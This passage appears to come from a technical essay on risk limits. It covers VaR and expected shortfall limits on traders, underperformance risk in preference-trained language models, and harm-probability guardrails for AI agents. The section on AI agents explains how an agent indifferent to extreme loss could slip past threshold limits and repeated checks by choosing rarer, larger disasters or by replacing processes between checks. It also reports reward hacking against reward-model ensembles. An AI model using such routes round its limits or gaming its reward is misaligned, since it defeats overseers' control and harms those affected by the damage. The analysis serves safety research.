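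Basak and Shapiro propose instead limiting the expected loss below the floor, valued at market prices. In the last column of the table, this loss is 4.07, the same as the VaR investor's. The good outcome is unchanged, but the investor now shifts money from the poor outcome to the disaster and ends with 38.4 there. However, wealth falls below 90 in 10% of cases, which would breach the VaR limit. The VaR limit compares much worse with the expected-loss limit than with no limit at all. Over the same range of assumptions, losses in the worst states under VaR were between 101% and 1,605% of those under the expected-loss limit, with the largest ratios for less risk-averse investors and longer horizons.

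The size of the problem depends on how prices move. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add sudden price jumps to the market model and find that the investor moves closer to full insurance, which makes the problem smaller.

### Recalculating the limit as events unfold

Basak and Shapiro's limit is checked only once, on the first day, when the investor must show that wealth on the last day will probably be above the floor. Suppose that halfway through the period, news rules out the good outcome in the three-outcome market, raising the chance of disaster from 1% to 10%. The investor is still following the approved plan, but recalculating the probability at that point would reveal a clear breach.

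*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (Cuoco, He and Isaenko, 2008) argues that VaR limits have a bad reputation because of models that are static or dynamically inconsistent. In the paper's own model, the trader must satisfy a VaR limit that the risk manager keeps recalculating with current information, and this lowers both the trader's exposure to risk and the probability of extreme losses compared with no limit. A Netspar thesis, *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, adds a single intermediate check and finds that this already reduces extreme risk-taking. In the thesis too, limits on expected loss do better than VaR limits.

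Basak and Shapiro had reported that the optimal policy keeps its three regions when the VaR limit applies repeatedly over time, which seems to contradict this. The models probably differ in what the trader can do between checks. If the trader can trade freely until the next check, each interval is the original problem over a shorter period, and the trader can again leave the most expensive states uninsured. In Cuoco and colleagues' model, the risk manager instead projects the loss over a short period, assuming that the trader's current portfolio proportions stay fixed. Limiting that projected loss limits the size of the trader's positions, and the trader needs large positions to build up a large hidden loss.

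This reply covers investors with concave utility. A trader who would lose their job whether the bank lost one billion or ten billion has different incentives.

### When expected shortfall fails as well

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, study a trader with an S-shaped utility function. Such a function is concave for gains but flattens for losses, so each further dollar lost lowers utility by less than the one before. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern in people's choices. Armstrong and Brigo point out that it can also be rational, because traders with limited liability lose at most their job and their reputation.

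For the theorem, only the far left of the curve matters. Armstrong and Brigo call a utility function u risk-seeking in the left tail if there are constants a > 0 and η between 0 and 1 such that, for all sufficiently large losses M,

u(−M) > −a × M^η.

The disutility of a loss must therefore grow more slowly than the loss, for instance as its square root. Any utility function with a lowest possible value satisfies this condition.

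The theorem also requires that the price of a dollar in a state, divided by that state's probability, grow without bound as one approaches the most expensive states. A trader who is risk-seeking in the left tail can then get as close as desired to the highest value of u, with any budget and under any limit on expected shortfall. The trader could do no better without a limit. The same holds for a VaR limit, which is weaker than a limit on expected shortfall at the same level.

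The proof uses a payoff with two values. The trader gains G with probability 1 − ε and loses M with probability ε, where ε is smaller than δ. The ruinous loss falls in the most expensive states.

1. The worst δ of cases contain the whole ruin and some ordinary gains, so the expected shortfall is [εM − (δ − ε)G] / δ. Setting this equal to the limit c gives M = [δc + (δ − ε)G] / ε. As ε shrinks, M grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the expected loss εM approaches the constant δ(c + G).
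2. By promising to pay M in the expensive states, the trader raises money today. The amount is the expected loss εM multiplied by the average ratio of price to probability in those states. The expected loss is roughly constant and the ratio grows without bound, so for small enough ε the proceeds cover the cost of G on any budget.
3. The ruin contributes at worst −ε × a × M^η to expected utility, which equals −a × ε^(1−η) × (εM)^η. The last factor stays bounded while ε^(1−η) goes to zero, so expected utility approaches u(G).
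4. G was arbitrary, so the trader can repeat the argument with a larger one.

Take a trader whose utility is √x for a gain of x and −2√M for a loss of M, with δ = 1%, G = 100 and an expected shortfall limit of zero:

| Probability of ruin | Loss in ruin | Trader's expected utility | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9.93 | 810 |
| 0.001% | 99,900 | 9.994 | 99,800 |
| 0.00001% | 9,999,900 | 9.9994 | 9,999,800 |

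All three payoffs have an expected shortfall of exactly zero, and all have a VaR of −100, because the trader gains 100 in more than 99% of cases. Their utility approaches 10, the utility of a guaranteed gain of 100. The last column shows how a more cautious employer would judge them, with large losses counting more than in proportion to their size.

If the interest rate is zero, a trader with no money of their own can afford these payoffs when a dollar in the ruinous state costs at least 100 times that state's probability, where 100 is 1/δ. In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2020) prove that in a complete market, a limit on expected shortfall at level δ fails if and only if there are states with positive total probability where the ratio of price to probability is at least 1/δ.

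The 2020 paper also traces the failure to one of the axioms of coherence. Suppose a trader finds a portfolio that costs nothing, has no measured risk and might make a gain. By positive homogeneity, a thousand copies of it also have no measured risk, and by subadditivity, adding them to any existing position doesn't raise that position's measured risk. If the market sells unlimited quantities at a fixed price, nothing stops the trader from buying more. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit based on any coherent measure fails against a risk-neutral trader with limited liability exactly when such a portfolio exists. Requiring coherence therefore fixes the problem of adding up risks but not this one.

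The theorem's practical importance depends on how extreme the ruin has to be. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, the ratio of price to probability is unbounded whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate, but it grows slowly. With the reward for bearing risk that Basak and Shapiro assumed (0.4) and a horizon of one year, the ratio reaches 100 only in states whose total probability is below 1 in 10^30. To gain 100 in this way, the trader would have to promise to pay more than 10^30 in those states, which no counterparty could take seriously.

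Armstrong and Brigo's test on options on the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, is more persuasive. Limits on expected shortfall failed even at very low δ for some fat-tailed probability models fitted to market data, but the result depended heavily on which model the risk manager used. A price far above the modelled probability may be a premium for bearing disaster risk, or the model may put the probability too low. The trader profits from the limit's weakness in either case. In a market of normally distributed assets, by contrast, a limit at δ = 1% fails only if the best portfolio earns more than 2.665 standard deviations above the risk-free return, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less.

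### Limits that do constrain such a trader

In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and Brigo also propose a limit that works. The risk manager ignores gains, raises each loss to a power γ greater than 1, and caps the average. With γ = 2, this caps the average squared loss, shown in the last column of the trader's table. They describe this as constraining the trader with a second, concave utility function.

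For a trader with limited liability, they prove that the cap binds if and only if the average of the price-to-probability ratio raised to the power γ/(γ − 1) is finite. The result assumes that no finite amount of money gives the trader maximum utility. For squared losses (γ = 2), the power is 2, and the two-valued payoff shows why the condition matters. If the average squared loss may not exceed K, then M is at most √(K/ε), and the expected loss εM is at most √(Kε), which goes to zero as ε does. The money the trader raises is this expected loss times the price ratio. When the ratio's average square is finite, the ratio grows too slowly to make up for the shrinking expected loss, so the trader raises less and less money as the disaster becomes rarer. The Black–Scholes model meets the condition for every γ above 1.

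The 2020 paper extends the result to incomplete markets. If a market has finitely many assets with fixed prices, a cap of this type fails only when the market offers a true arbitrage, a chance of profit with no possibility of loss. One disadvantage of the cap compared with the ordinary thresholds is that someone has to choose γ and K, and so decide how much worse a loss of a million is than a loss of a thousand.

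Frequent recalculation can help here too. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, let the risk manager compute VaR or expected shortfall at every moment over a short window, assuming that the trader's current position stays fixed. For a trader who can hold only a stock and a riskless bond, the projected loss is Gaussian, and its size is proportional to the position. The limit then amounts to a cap on the position whenever the stock's Sharpe ratio (its expected return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility) is below a critical value. When the interest rate is zero, the critical values are

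- for VaR, z / √Δ, where z is the corresponding Gaussian quantile (2.33 at δ = 1%) and Δ is the length of the window in years;
- for expected shortfall, the same formula with the Gaussian expected shortfall (2.67 at δ = 1%) in place of z.

With a window of 30 trading days, these come to 6.7 and 7.7. The stock in the numerical example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, so the condition is easy to meet. The critical value does not depend on the risk limit, but the limit does determine how large a position the trader may hold.

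A trader who builds the two-valued payoff out of ordinary stock needs enormous positions near the end, when a small price movement decides between the gain and the ruin, so a cap on positions prevents it. A cap counts as effective as long as, at each time before the end, there is some level of wealth from which the trader can no longer reach the best possible result. A loose cap can still leave the employer worse off. In an example with an initial capital of 1, the employer would have been better off with no trading once the limit on expected shortfall exceeded about 1.3. When the stock offers no excess return, the trader takes the largest permitted position whenever wealth is below a certain boundary and sells all the stock when wealth is above it.

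The protection disappears if the trader can buy derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on the stock's later price. The trader then buys the two-valued payoff directly. Whenever market movements bring the measured risk close to the limit, the trader exchanges the contract for one with a rarer and larger loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can reach any desired expected utility with a finite number of exchanges while satisfying the limit throughout. They suggest utility-based limits or stress tests for such traders.

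### Which assumptions an AI agent would have to meet

All these results concern idealised investors, and how far even human traders behaved this way is a historical question. Indifference to extreme loss is an easier assumption for an AI agent to meet. An agent meets it completely if its reward omits the damage, as in the shortcut problem, or if its reward has a minimum, for example because a training episode ends with the same fixed penalty after any failure, however serious. An agent trained on a reward that subtracts damage in full does not meet it, and with D above 990 would never take the shortcut, even without a limit. But designers who trusted their reward to reflect all damage would have little need for a threshold, so the assumption is most likely to hold in the cases where designers add one.

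Because of this indifference, a plain probability threshold fails if the agent has even one profitable action whose damage has no upper bound. Expected shortfall fails only if the environment also offers rewards that keep growing as ruin becomes less likely.

Suppose the agent can choose a shortcut with any damage D, and every shortcut earns 1,000. Under the limit on expected shortfall, the agent may use a shortcut with frequency 1/D, so the expected gain is at most 1,000/D, and the largest disasters are the least attractive. If a shortcut instead earns D × √D, the permitted frequency is still 1/D, but the expected gain is about √D. This grows without bound, so the best policy moves towards ever larger and rarer disasters. A cap of 100 on the average squared damage would make larger disasters less attractive again, because the permitted frequency would be 100/D² and the expected gain would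 fall to about 100/√D.

An agent that trades options or sells insurance may face payoffs of the second kind, since Armstrong and Brigo describe those markets. An agent that earns a score between 0 and 1 for each completed task does not face such payoffs, because its gain from rare disasters is at most their probability. A limit on expected shortfall therefore does constrain it, provided that the estimate of expected shortfall includes those disasters.

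Basak and Shapiro's result requires a fixed budget that the decision-maker can move between states, but not indifference or unbounded payments. A developer with a fixed amount of time for safety work may be in this position. If the target is a total failure rate below δ, the quickest way to reach it is to take time from the rare, difficult failures and spend it on those that are common and easy to fix. This makes the remaining failures more severe only if work on them would have reduced their severity.

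Repeated checks on a running agent help only if a large loss requires a large and visible build-up, as it does for a trader who holds only stock. An agent that can start a process with a small chance of a very large loss much later is like a trader with access to derivatives. Each check may put the probability of a large loss below δ, and the agent may replace the process with another before the estimate rises.

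## Judging a trained policy by its chance of being worse than the reference

Developers who train a language model on human preferences do not know the true reward of an answer, unlike the traders in Armstrong and Brigo's models, who know what every payoff is worth to them. The developers collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, fit a reward model (a network that predicts these judgements as a number), and train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. The language model before this last step is the reference policy. If the reward model is wrong, training can make the language model worse than the reference policy.

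Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, define risk as the probability of this outcome:

P(true reward of the new policy ≤ true reward of the reference policy).

This is the underperformance risk. Their method lowers it by moving the policy less where the reward estimate is uncertain.

To show that reward models are unreliable, ten of them were built by attaching separate output layers to one copy of Gemma 2B, a small language model, and training these layers on about 50,000 comparisons. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4 on each of four benchmark sets. The gap between the scores of a preferred answer and a rejected one also varied across the ten models, so their scores did not differ merely by a constant.

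### A noisy reward and a limited move

Let rᵢ be the true reward of answer i and Rᵢ its estimate. Banerjee and colleagues assume that

Rᵢ = rᵢ + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σᵢ², independently for each answer. The estimate may therefore be imprecise, but it is right on average.

Training changes the probability of answer i by dᵢ, and the true gain over the reference policy is Σ dᵢrᵢ. The developer chooses the changes that maximise the estimated gain, Σ dᵢRᵢ, within a trust region, which limits how far training may move the policy. The standard method, which they call vanilla, treats all answers alike:

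Σ dᵢ² ≤ ε.

The variance-aware method weights each change by the uncertainty of the estimate:

Σ σᵢ²dᵢ² ≤ ε′.

The variance-aware method sets ε′ to ε times the smallest variance so that it never permits a move that the vanilla method forbids. The paper's theorem states that the variance-aware policy's underperformance risk is no higher than the vanilla policy's.

### Reducing the comparison to a half-space

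The proof turns a question about policies into a question about which estimates lead training in the wrong direction.

1. The best permitted vanilla move makes dᵢ proportional to Rᵢ. The best variance-aware move makes it proportional to Rᵢ/σᵢ², so an answer with twice the variance gets half the change.
2. The vanilla policy is therefore no better than the reference exactly when Σ Rᵢrᵢ ≤ 0, and the variance-aware policy exactly when Σ Rᵢrᵢ/σᵢ² ≤ 0.
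3. Each condition is linear in the estimates. If one plots every possible set of estimates as a point, the harmful ones fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.
4. A weighted sum of Gaussian estimates is Gaussian, so the chance of landing in the half-space depends only on the sum's mean and standard deviation. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, the two risks are

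   vanilla: Φ(−Σ rᵢ² / √(Σ σᵢ²rᵢ²)),

   variance-aware: Φ(−√(Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ²)).
5. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σ rᵢ²)² ≤ (Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ²) × (Σ σᵢ²rᵢ²), so the second risk cannot exceed the first.

Consider a model that can give answer A, give answer B or decline. Declining has a known reward of zero. Any probability that A and B gain comes from declining, and only the changes to A and B count towards the trust region. Both answers have a true reward of 1, but the reward estimates have a variance of 0.1 for A and 2 for B. Vanilla training fails to improve on the reference when the two estimates add up to zero or less, which happens 8.4% of the time. Variance-aware training fails to improve on it when 10 times A's estimate plus half of B's is zero or less. This happens only 0.06% of the time, because it almost requires A's precise estimate to have the wrong sign.

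The same argument shows more generally that, among all trust regions that weight the squared changes, the one that uses the variances as weights has the lowest risk. If the trust region weights each squared change by some positive number wᵢ, the best move is proportional to Rᵢ/wᵢ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its risk is at least the variance-aware risk, with equality when wᵢ = σᵢ². When the errors of different answers are correlated, the full covariance matrix replaces the separate variances.

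In their proof, Banerjee and colleagues ignore the requirement that probabilities add up to one. As a result, their formulas imply that adding 100 to every true reward would almost eliminate the risk, even though this does not change which policy is better. When the requirement is included, only differences between rewards matter, and the variance-aware policy still has the lower risk.

Probabilities also cannot be negative, which limits the theorem more seriously. Once a move is large enough to push some answer's probability to zero, the best moves no longer have the simple form in step 1. If the trust region includes every policy, both methods put all the probability on the answer with the highest estimate, so the variance-aware method no longer has an advantage.

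### What the experiments measured

Banerjee and colleagues begin with a three-armed bandit, a problem in which a policy assigns probabilities to three options and earns the average reward. The worst option has the least certain estimate, so it often looks like the best. Starting from equal probabilities, with an average reward of 1.48, they drew 1,000 sets of Gaussian estimates and trained a policy on each. Vanilla policies had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, and variance-aware policies 0.15%. (A simple count out of 1,000 would be a multiple of 0.1%, so the second figure probably comes from a fitted curve.)

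The bandit suits the method well because its variances are very unequal. If all the estimates had the same variance, both methods would choose the same direction. In another simulation, the variance of the policies' returns was 16 times higher under vanilla training when the reward variances lay between 3 and 100, but only 1.5 times higher when they lay between 3 and 10.

The language-model experiments used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The vanilla version subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. The variance-aware version multiplies this penalty by the variance of the answer's reward. The penalty's strength was adjusted so that both versions ended at a similar distance from the reference.

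GPT-2 was trained on the average score of the ten Gemma reward models, and a larger reward model based on Llama 3 then supplied the "true" reward. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B were trained on scores for the aesthetic value of a text. A commercial language model gave each text an interval between 1 and 100 to represent the range of human opinion. The training reward was a random number from that interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. Each method produced 80 policies for each of seven combinations.

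| Model and source of reward | Mean true reward, vanilla / variance-aware | Variance across policies, vanilla / variance-aware | Underperformance risk, vanilla / variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.076 / 0.012 | 29% / 5% |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 / 29.25 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 48% / 41% |
| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 / 33.06 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 36% / 7% |
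| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 / 45.98 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 18% / 6% |
| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 / 28.36 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 29% / 24% |
| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 / 32.13 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 39% / 16% |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 / 46.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 29% / 24% |

The means are statistically indistinguishable, but the variance-aware method has lower variance in every row. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions in risk are statistically significant at the 5% level. Four clearly are, but for the other three (48% to 41%, and 29% to 24% twice), the test they name gives p-values of about 0.2 with 80 policies per method, not the 0.028 to 0.042 they report. The evidence that the method lowers variance is therefore stronger than the evidence that every setting has a lower risk.

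For Qwen with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ratio of the vanilla method's variance to the variance-aware method's was 4.5 with scores from 1 to 100 and 1.8 with scores from 1 to 10. As in the simulation, the benefit shrank as the uncertainties became more alike.

### Underperformance risk as a value-at-risk limit

Let the loss L be the reference policy's true reward minus the new policy's, so that L is positive when training has made the system worse. Underperformance risk is then P(L ≥ 0). A developer who requires this risk to be at most δ imposes the threshold P(L > c) ≤ δ with c = 0, except that a tie also counts as a failure. In the Gaussian model, ties have probability zero if some answer has a nonzero true reward, so the requirement is equivalent to VaR at level 1−δ being at most 0.

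Banerjee and colleagues compare risks but do not set a threshold δ. If a developer set δ at 10%, the variance-aware method would pass in three of the seven language-model settings and the vanilla method would pass in none.

The probability in the theorem is taken over repeated estimates of a fixed true reward, as though the developer could train the reward models again and again. A developer with only one estimate cannot calculate this probability, because the formula contains the true rewards. A Bayesian reading avoids this problem. If all rewards were equally plausible beforehand, the developer's belief about the true reward would be Gaussian around the estimate, with the same variances. The variance-aware policy also has the lowest probability of underperforming under that belief, and the formula is the same with the estimates Rᵢ in place of the true rewards rᵢ.

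On either reading, the chance of being worse than the reference doesn't depend on the size of the trust region. Suppose a model can only answer or decline, and does each half the time. Declining is again worth zero. The true reward of answering is 1, and the standard deviation of its estimate is also 1. Training raises the probability of answering by √ε if the estimate is positive and lowers it by the same amount otherwise. The estimate has the wrong sign, which makes the trained policy worse than the reference, with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9%.

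| Limit ε | Change in probability | True reward of answering | Standard deviation of the estimate | Underperformance risk | Loss if training goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.2 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.9% | 100 |

Quadrupling ε, the limit on the squared distance, doubles every loss but doesn't change the chance of being worse than the reference. This holds until ε reaches 0.25, when the model either always answers or always declines. Expected shortfall at 5% equals the last column, because training has gone wrong in all of the worst 5% of cases.

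The same cancellation makes one of the theorem's conditions unnecessary. Banerjee and colleagues choose ε′ so that the variance-aware trust region fits inside the vanilla one, but the inequality between the risks holds for any ε′ within the theorem's range. So a variance-aware policy that moves ten times as far from the reference as the vanilla policy can have the lower risk and much larger losses.

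In the last row of the table, the true reward and the noise are both 1,000 times larger, but the risk is still 15.9%. An error in tone and an error that destroys a company's records can therefore have the same risk. Harm-probability guardrails also face the problem of distinguishing degrees of catastrophe.

Both examples depend on setting the loss limit at zero. Multiplying a loss by a positive number never changes its sign, so P(L > 0) stays the same however large the losses become. With a loss limit of c = 0.15 and δ = 5%, the policy in the first row would pass and the other three would fail. A positive c makes the test sensitive to scale, but once a loss exceeds c, increasing it further does not change the result.

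Earlier criteria for uncertain rewards avoided this problem because they measured an amount. In 2010, Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied percentile criteria for sequential decision problems with uncertain parameters. Such a criterion looks for the policy that can guarantee the highest return with a given probability, such as 95%. This is still a VaR criterion, but if the return is Gaussian, the guaranteed return at 95% is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, so multiplying all rewards by 1,000 also multiplies the guaranteed return by 1,000.

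Banerjee and colleagues motivate their method with an objective of the same form, the estimated gain minus β times its standard deviation. For a single move chosen in advance, β = 1.645 gives a 95% lower bound on the true gain. But an optimiser chooses its move after seeing the estimates, so the bound has to hold for every possible move at once. In their proof, this requires β to grow with the square root of the number of prompt–answer pairs. That number is enormous for a language model, so the bound explains the shape of the penalty but is of little use as a numerical guarantee.

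### When a lower risk also means smaller losses

For Gaussian gains with the same positive mean, ranking policies by underperformance risk gives the same order as ranking them by expected shortfall. If the gain has mean m and standard deviation s, the two measures are

underperformance risk = Φ(−m/s),

expected shortfall at 5% = −m + 2.063 × s.

With m fixed, both fall when s falls. This is a case of the general result for elliptical distributions. It fits the language-model experiments fairly well because the two methods had nearly equal means and the variance-aware policies had a smaller spread.

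For GPT-2, if true reward were normally distributed across policies, the published means, variances and risks would imply a reference policy reward of about 0.16 for both methods. Expected shortfall at 5% would then be about 0.42 for vanilla training and 0.05 for variance-aware training. This reduction is proportionally larger than the fall in the risk of being worse than the reference, from 29% to 5%.

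This defence works only if the policies have equal mean gains. Suppose the first policy's gain has a mean and standard deviation of 0.1, while the second's has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 10. The second has the lower underperformance risk, 11.5% against 15.9%, but its expected shortfall at 5% is 8.6, about 80 times that of the first. A developer might still prefer the second policy for its much higher average, but underperformance risk alone would not show its larger downside.

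Even in the theorem's setting, the gains are not exactly Gaussian. The optimal move always uses the whole trust region, so its length does not vary with the estimates as a Gaussian gain would require. In the model that only answers or declines, every result is a gain or loss of the same size. With many answers of comparable importance, the distribution is close to Gaussian.

Banerjee and colleagues do not report how far the underperforming policies fell below the reference. Their appendices give neither the average loss among these policies nor the result of the worst one, but the published variances allow a rough estimate. In the six settings with scores from 1 to 100, the standard deviation across vanilla policies was between 0.22 and 0.42 points. If the results were normally distributed, the worst 5% would average less than 0.9 points below the reference. The 48% risk in the second row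 of the results would then be a large chance of a very small loss.

Banerjee and colleagues list as a limitation that they measure only the probability of underperforming. They say CVaR and worst-case regret could capture other aspects. The omission probably matters little for their experiments, but it would matter more if a developer used the same probability to approve an agent whose worst mistakes are far larger than its ordinary ones.

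### Errors that all reward models share

The theorem also assumes that estimates are right on average. An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its members disagree, so it misses mistakes they all share.

In the earlier example, the model can give answer A, give answer B or decline. If the ensemble estimates a reward of 1 for both answers, with a variance of 0.1 for A and 2 for B, the variance-aware method divides each estimate by its variance and so raises A's probability 20 times as much as B's. If training takes 21 percentage points away from declining, 20 go to A and 1 goes to B. The vanilla method gives 10.5 points to each.

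On the Bayesian reading, if the noise model were correct, the variance-aware policy would have a 0.06% chance of underperforming the reference, and the vanilla policy would have an 8.4% chance. But all the reward models might overrate A, perhaps because it sounds confident.

| True reward of A | True reward of B | Change under variance-aware training | Change under vanilla training |
|---|---|---|---|
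| 1 | 1 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| −10 | 1 | −1.99 | −0.95 |

In the second row, vanilla training improves on the reference policy, while variance-aware training makes it worse. In the last row, both do harm, but the variance-aware policy does about twice as much because it relied on the answer the models agreed on.

This failure comes from the uncertainty model, not from the use of quantiles. A developer who replaced underperformance risk with expected shortfall, calculated from the same estimates and variances, would get −0.08 for the variance-aware policy and 0.10 for the vanilla one. The developer would still choose the variance-aware policy, wrongly, and would even expect an average gain in its worst 5% of cases. Using the full covariance matrix does not help either if the developer estimates it from the ensemble, because it measures deviations from the ensemble's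 average, which contains the shared error.

Research on reward models gives good reason to expect such errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward, but do not eliminate it, because the members make similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The ten Gemma models differ even less, since they share one frozen network and have separate weights only in the final layer, 20,480 in total. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving that the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual error. They attributed this partly to the members all starting from one language model.

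An optimiser can also find errors that evaluators share but that are rare in ordinary answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using the combined judgement of several evaluator models as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator, although the reward curve was smoother with several.

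The experiments by Banerjee and colleagues mostly cannot detect this problem. In six of the seven settings, the true reward is defined as the midpoint of the interval from which the training reward is drawn, so the training reward is correct on average and no shared error can exist. Only the GPT-2 experiment used a separate judge, the larger Llama-based reward model. The variance-aware method did well there, which is some evidence that its variances were informative, but that evidence comes from one small language model and one judge. Banerjee and colleagues list poorly calibrated variances, including systematic bias across prompts, among the method's limitations. Finding such a bias requires information from outside the ensemble, such as new human ratings of answers on which all the reward models agree.

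## Blocking actions whose probability of harm is too high

Underperformance risk describes a whole policy, and developers can estimate it before release. A harm-probability guardrail checks each action just before the running agent takes it. A separate program estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold C. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) investigates what such a program can guarantee when nobody knows the true probability.

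In their framework, harm is a variable H that equals 1 if a harmful outcome follows the action and 0 if not, so the rule P(H = 1) ≤ C limits the probability of a yes-or-no event. The designers decide what counts as harm and may describe it in ordinary language.

### The most cautious plausible theory

The program uses a list of theories about the world. Each theory gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for the harm each action would cause. To get each theory's posterior weight, the program multiplies the theory's prior weight by the probability it gave to the actual observations, then rescales all the weights to add up to one.

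Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate is never lower than the correct member's. But for almost any action, a long list of theories will usually include one that assigns it a high probability of harm, so the program also has to consider how plausible each theory is.

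Suppose three theories remain after some observations, and the guardrail has a threshold of C = 2%:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability of the action | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Second | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Third | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The weighted average is 1.32%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. If the third theory is true, the chance of harm is 20%.

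When observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues select the theory with the largest product in the last column and use its harm probability as their estimate. Here the third theory has the largest product, so the guardrail blocks the action. They prove that, after some finite number of observations, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The symbols w and h denote a theory's weight and harm probability, T denotes the true theory, and S denotes the selected one.

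1. As observations accumulate, the true theory's weight approaches one, so from some point on w_T is at least w_S.
2. The selected theory has the largest product, so w_S × h_S ≥ w_T × h_T.
3. Replacing w_S with the larger w_T on the left gives w_T × h_S ≥ w_T × h_T, and so h_S ≥ h_T.

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior weight. If the only two theories are that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, but the coin is fair, the weights swing between them forever. The theorem also doesn't include a bound on how many observations are enough, so a designer cannot tell when the guarantee has begun to apply.

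An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before, so the true theory's weight may never approach one. Bengio and colleagues use a weaker fact: with probability at least 1−δ, this weight never falls below δ times its prior value. They compare the inverse of the weight to the price of a stock that does not rise on average. The chance that such a price ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, since otherwise buying the stock and waiting for that growth would be profitable on average.

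The guardrail for dependent data ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. In the table, the second theory's share is 25/95, or 26%, and the third's is 5%. With α = 10%, the guardrail drops the third theory, estimates a 1% probability of harm and allows the action. With α = 1%, it keeps all three, estimates 20% and blocks the action.

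If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1−δ the estimate is high enough for every action at every time. For example, if the prior weight is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100,000, so a theory with a posterior weight of 1 in 100,000 may be enough to block an action. Designers have to guess the true theory's prior weight because they do not know which theory is true.

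Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that keeps every theory. It equals the largest product of a theory's weight and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With the same numbers, a theory with a weight of 1% and a harm probability of 1% gives a bound of 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues built a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and the game has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions in which both lists have a one, and the actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory, and all the theories start with equal weight.

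The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a fixed level, which is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. Each pull of the most profitable arm therefore has about a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and compared the bounds with the weighted average and with a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true harm probabilities. The weighted average produced no deaths at low thresholds but frequent deaths at higher ones, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. The dependent-data guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near zero, so both deaths and rewards were low. It rarely rejected anything when α was near one, and deaths were frequent. The independent-data guardrail, whose assumptions the game violates,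 was about as conservative as the dependent-data guardrail with a low α.

A separate run of 10,000 episodes, with randomly chosen actions and no blocking, tested how often the estimate was at least the true harm probability. Since every theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is about 90% for α = 0.0001 but guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. For larger α, the actual frequency was well above the guarantee, but mainly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that probability.

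### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail based on "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. The guardrail can block an action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. The second test accounts for ambiguity in what the designers meant by harm, but it still gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether an action is harmful.

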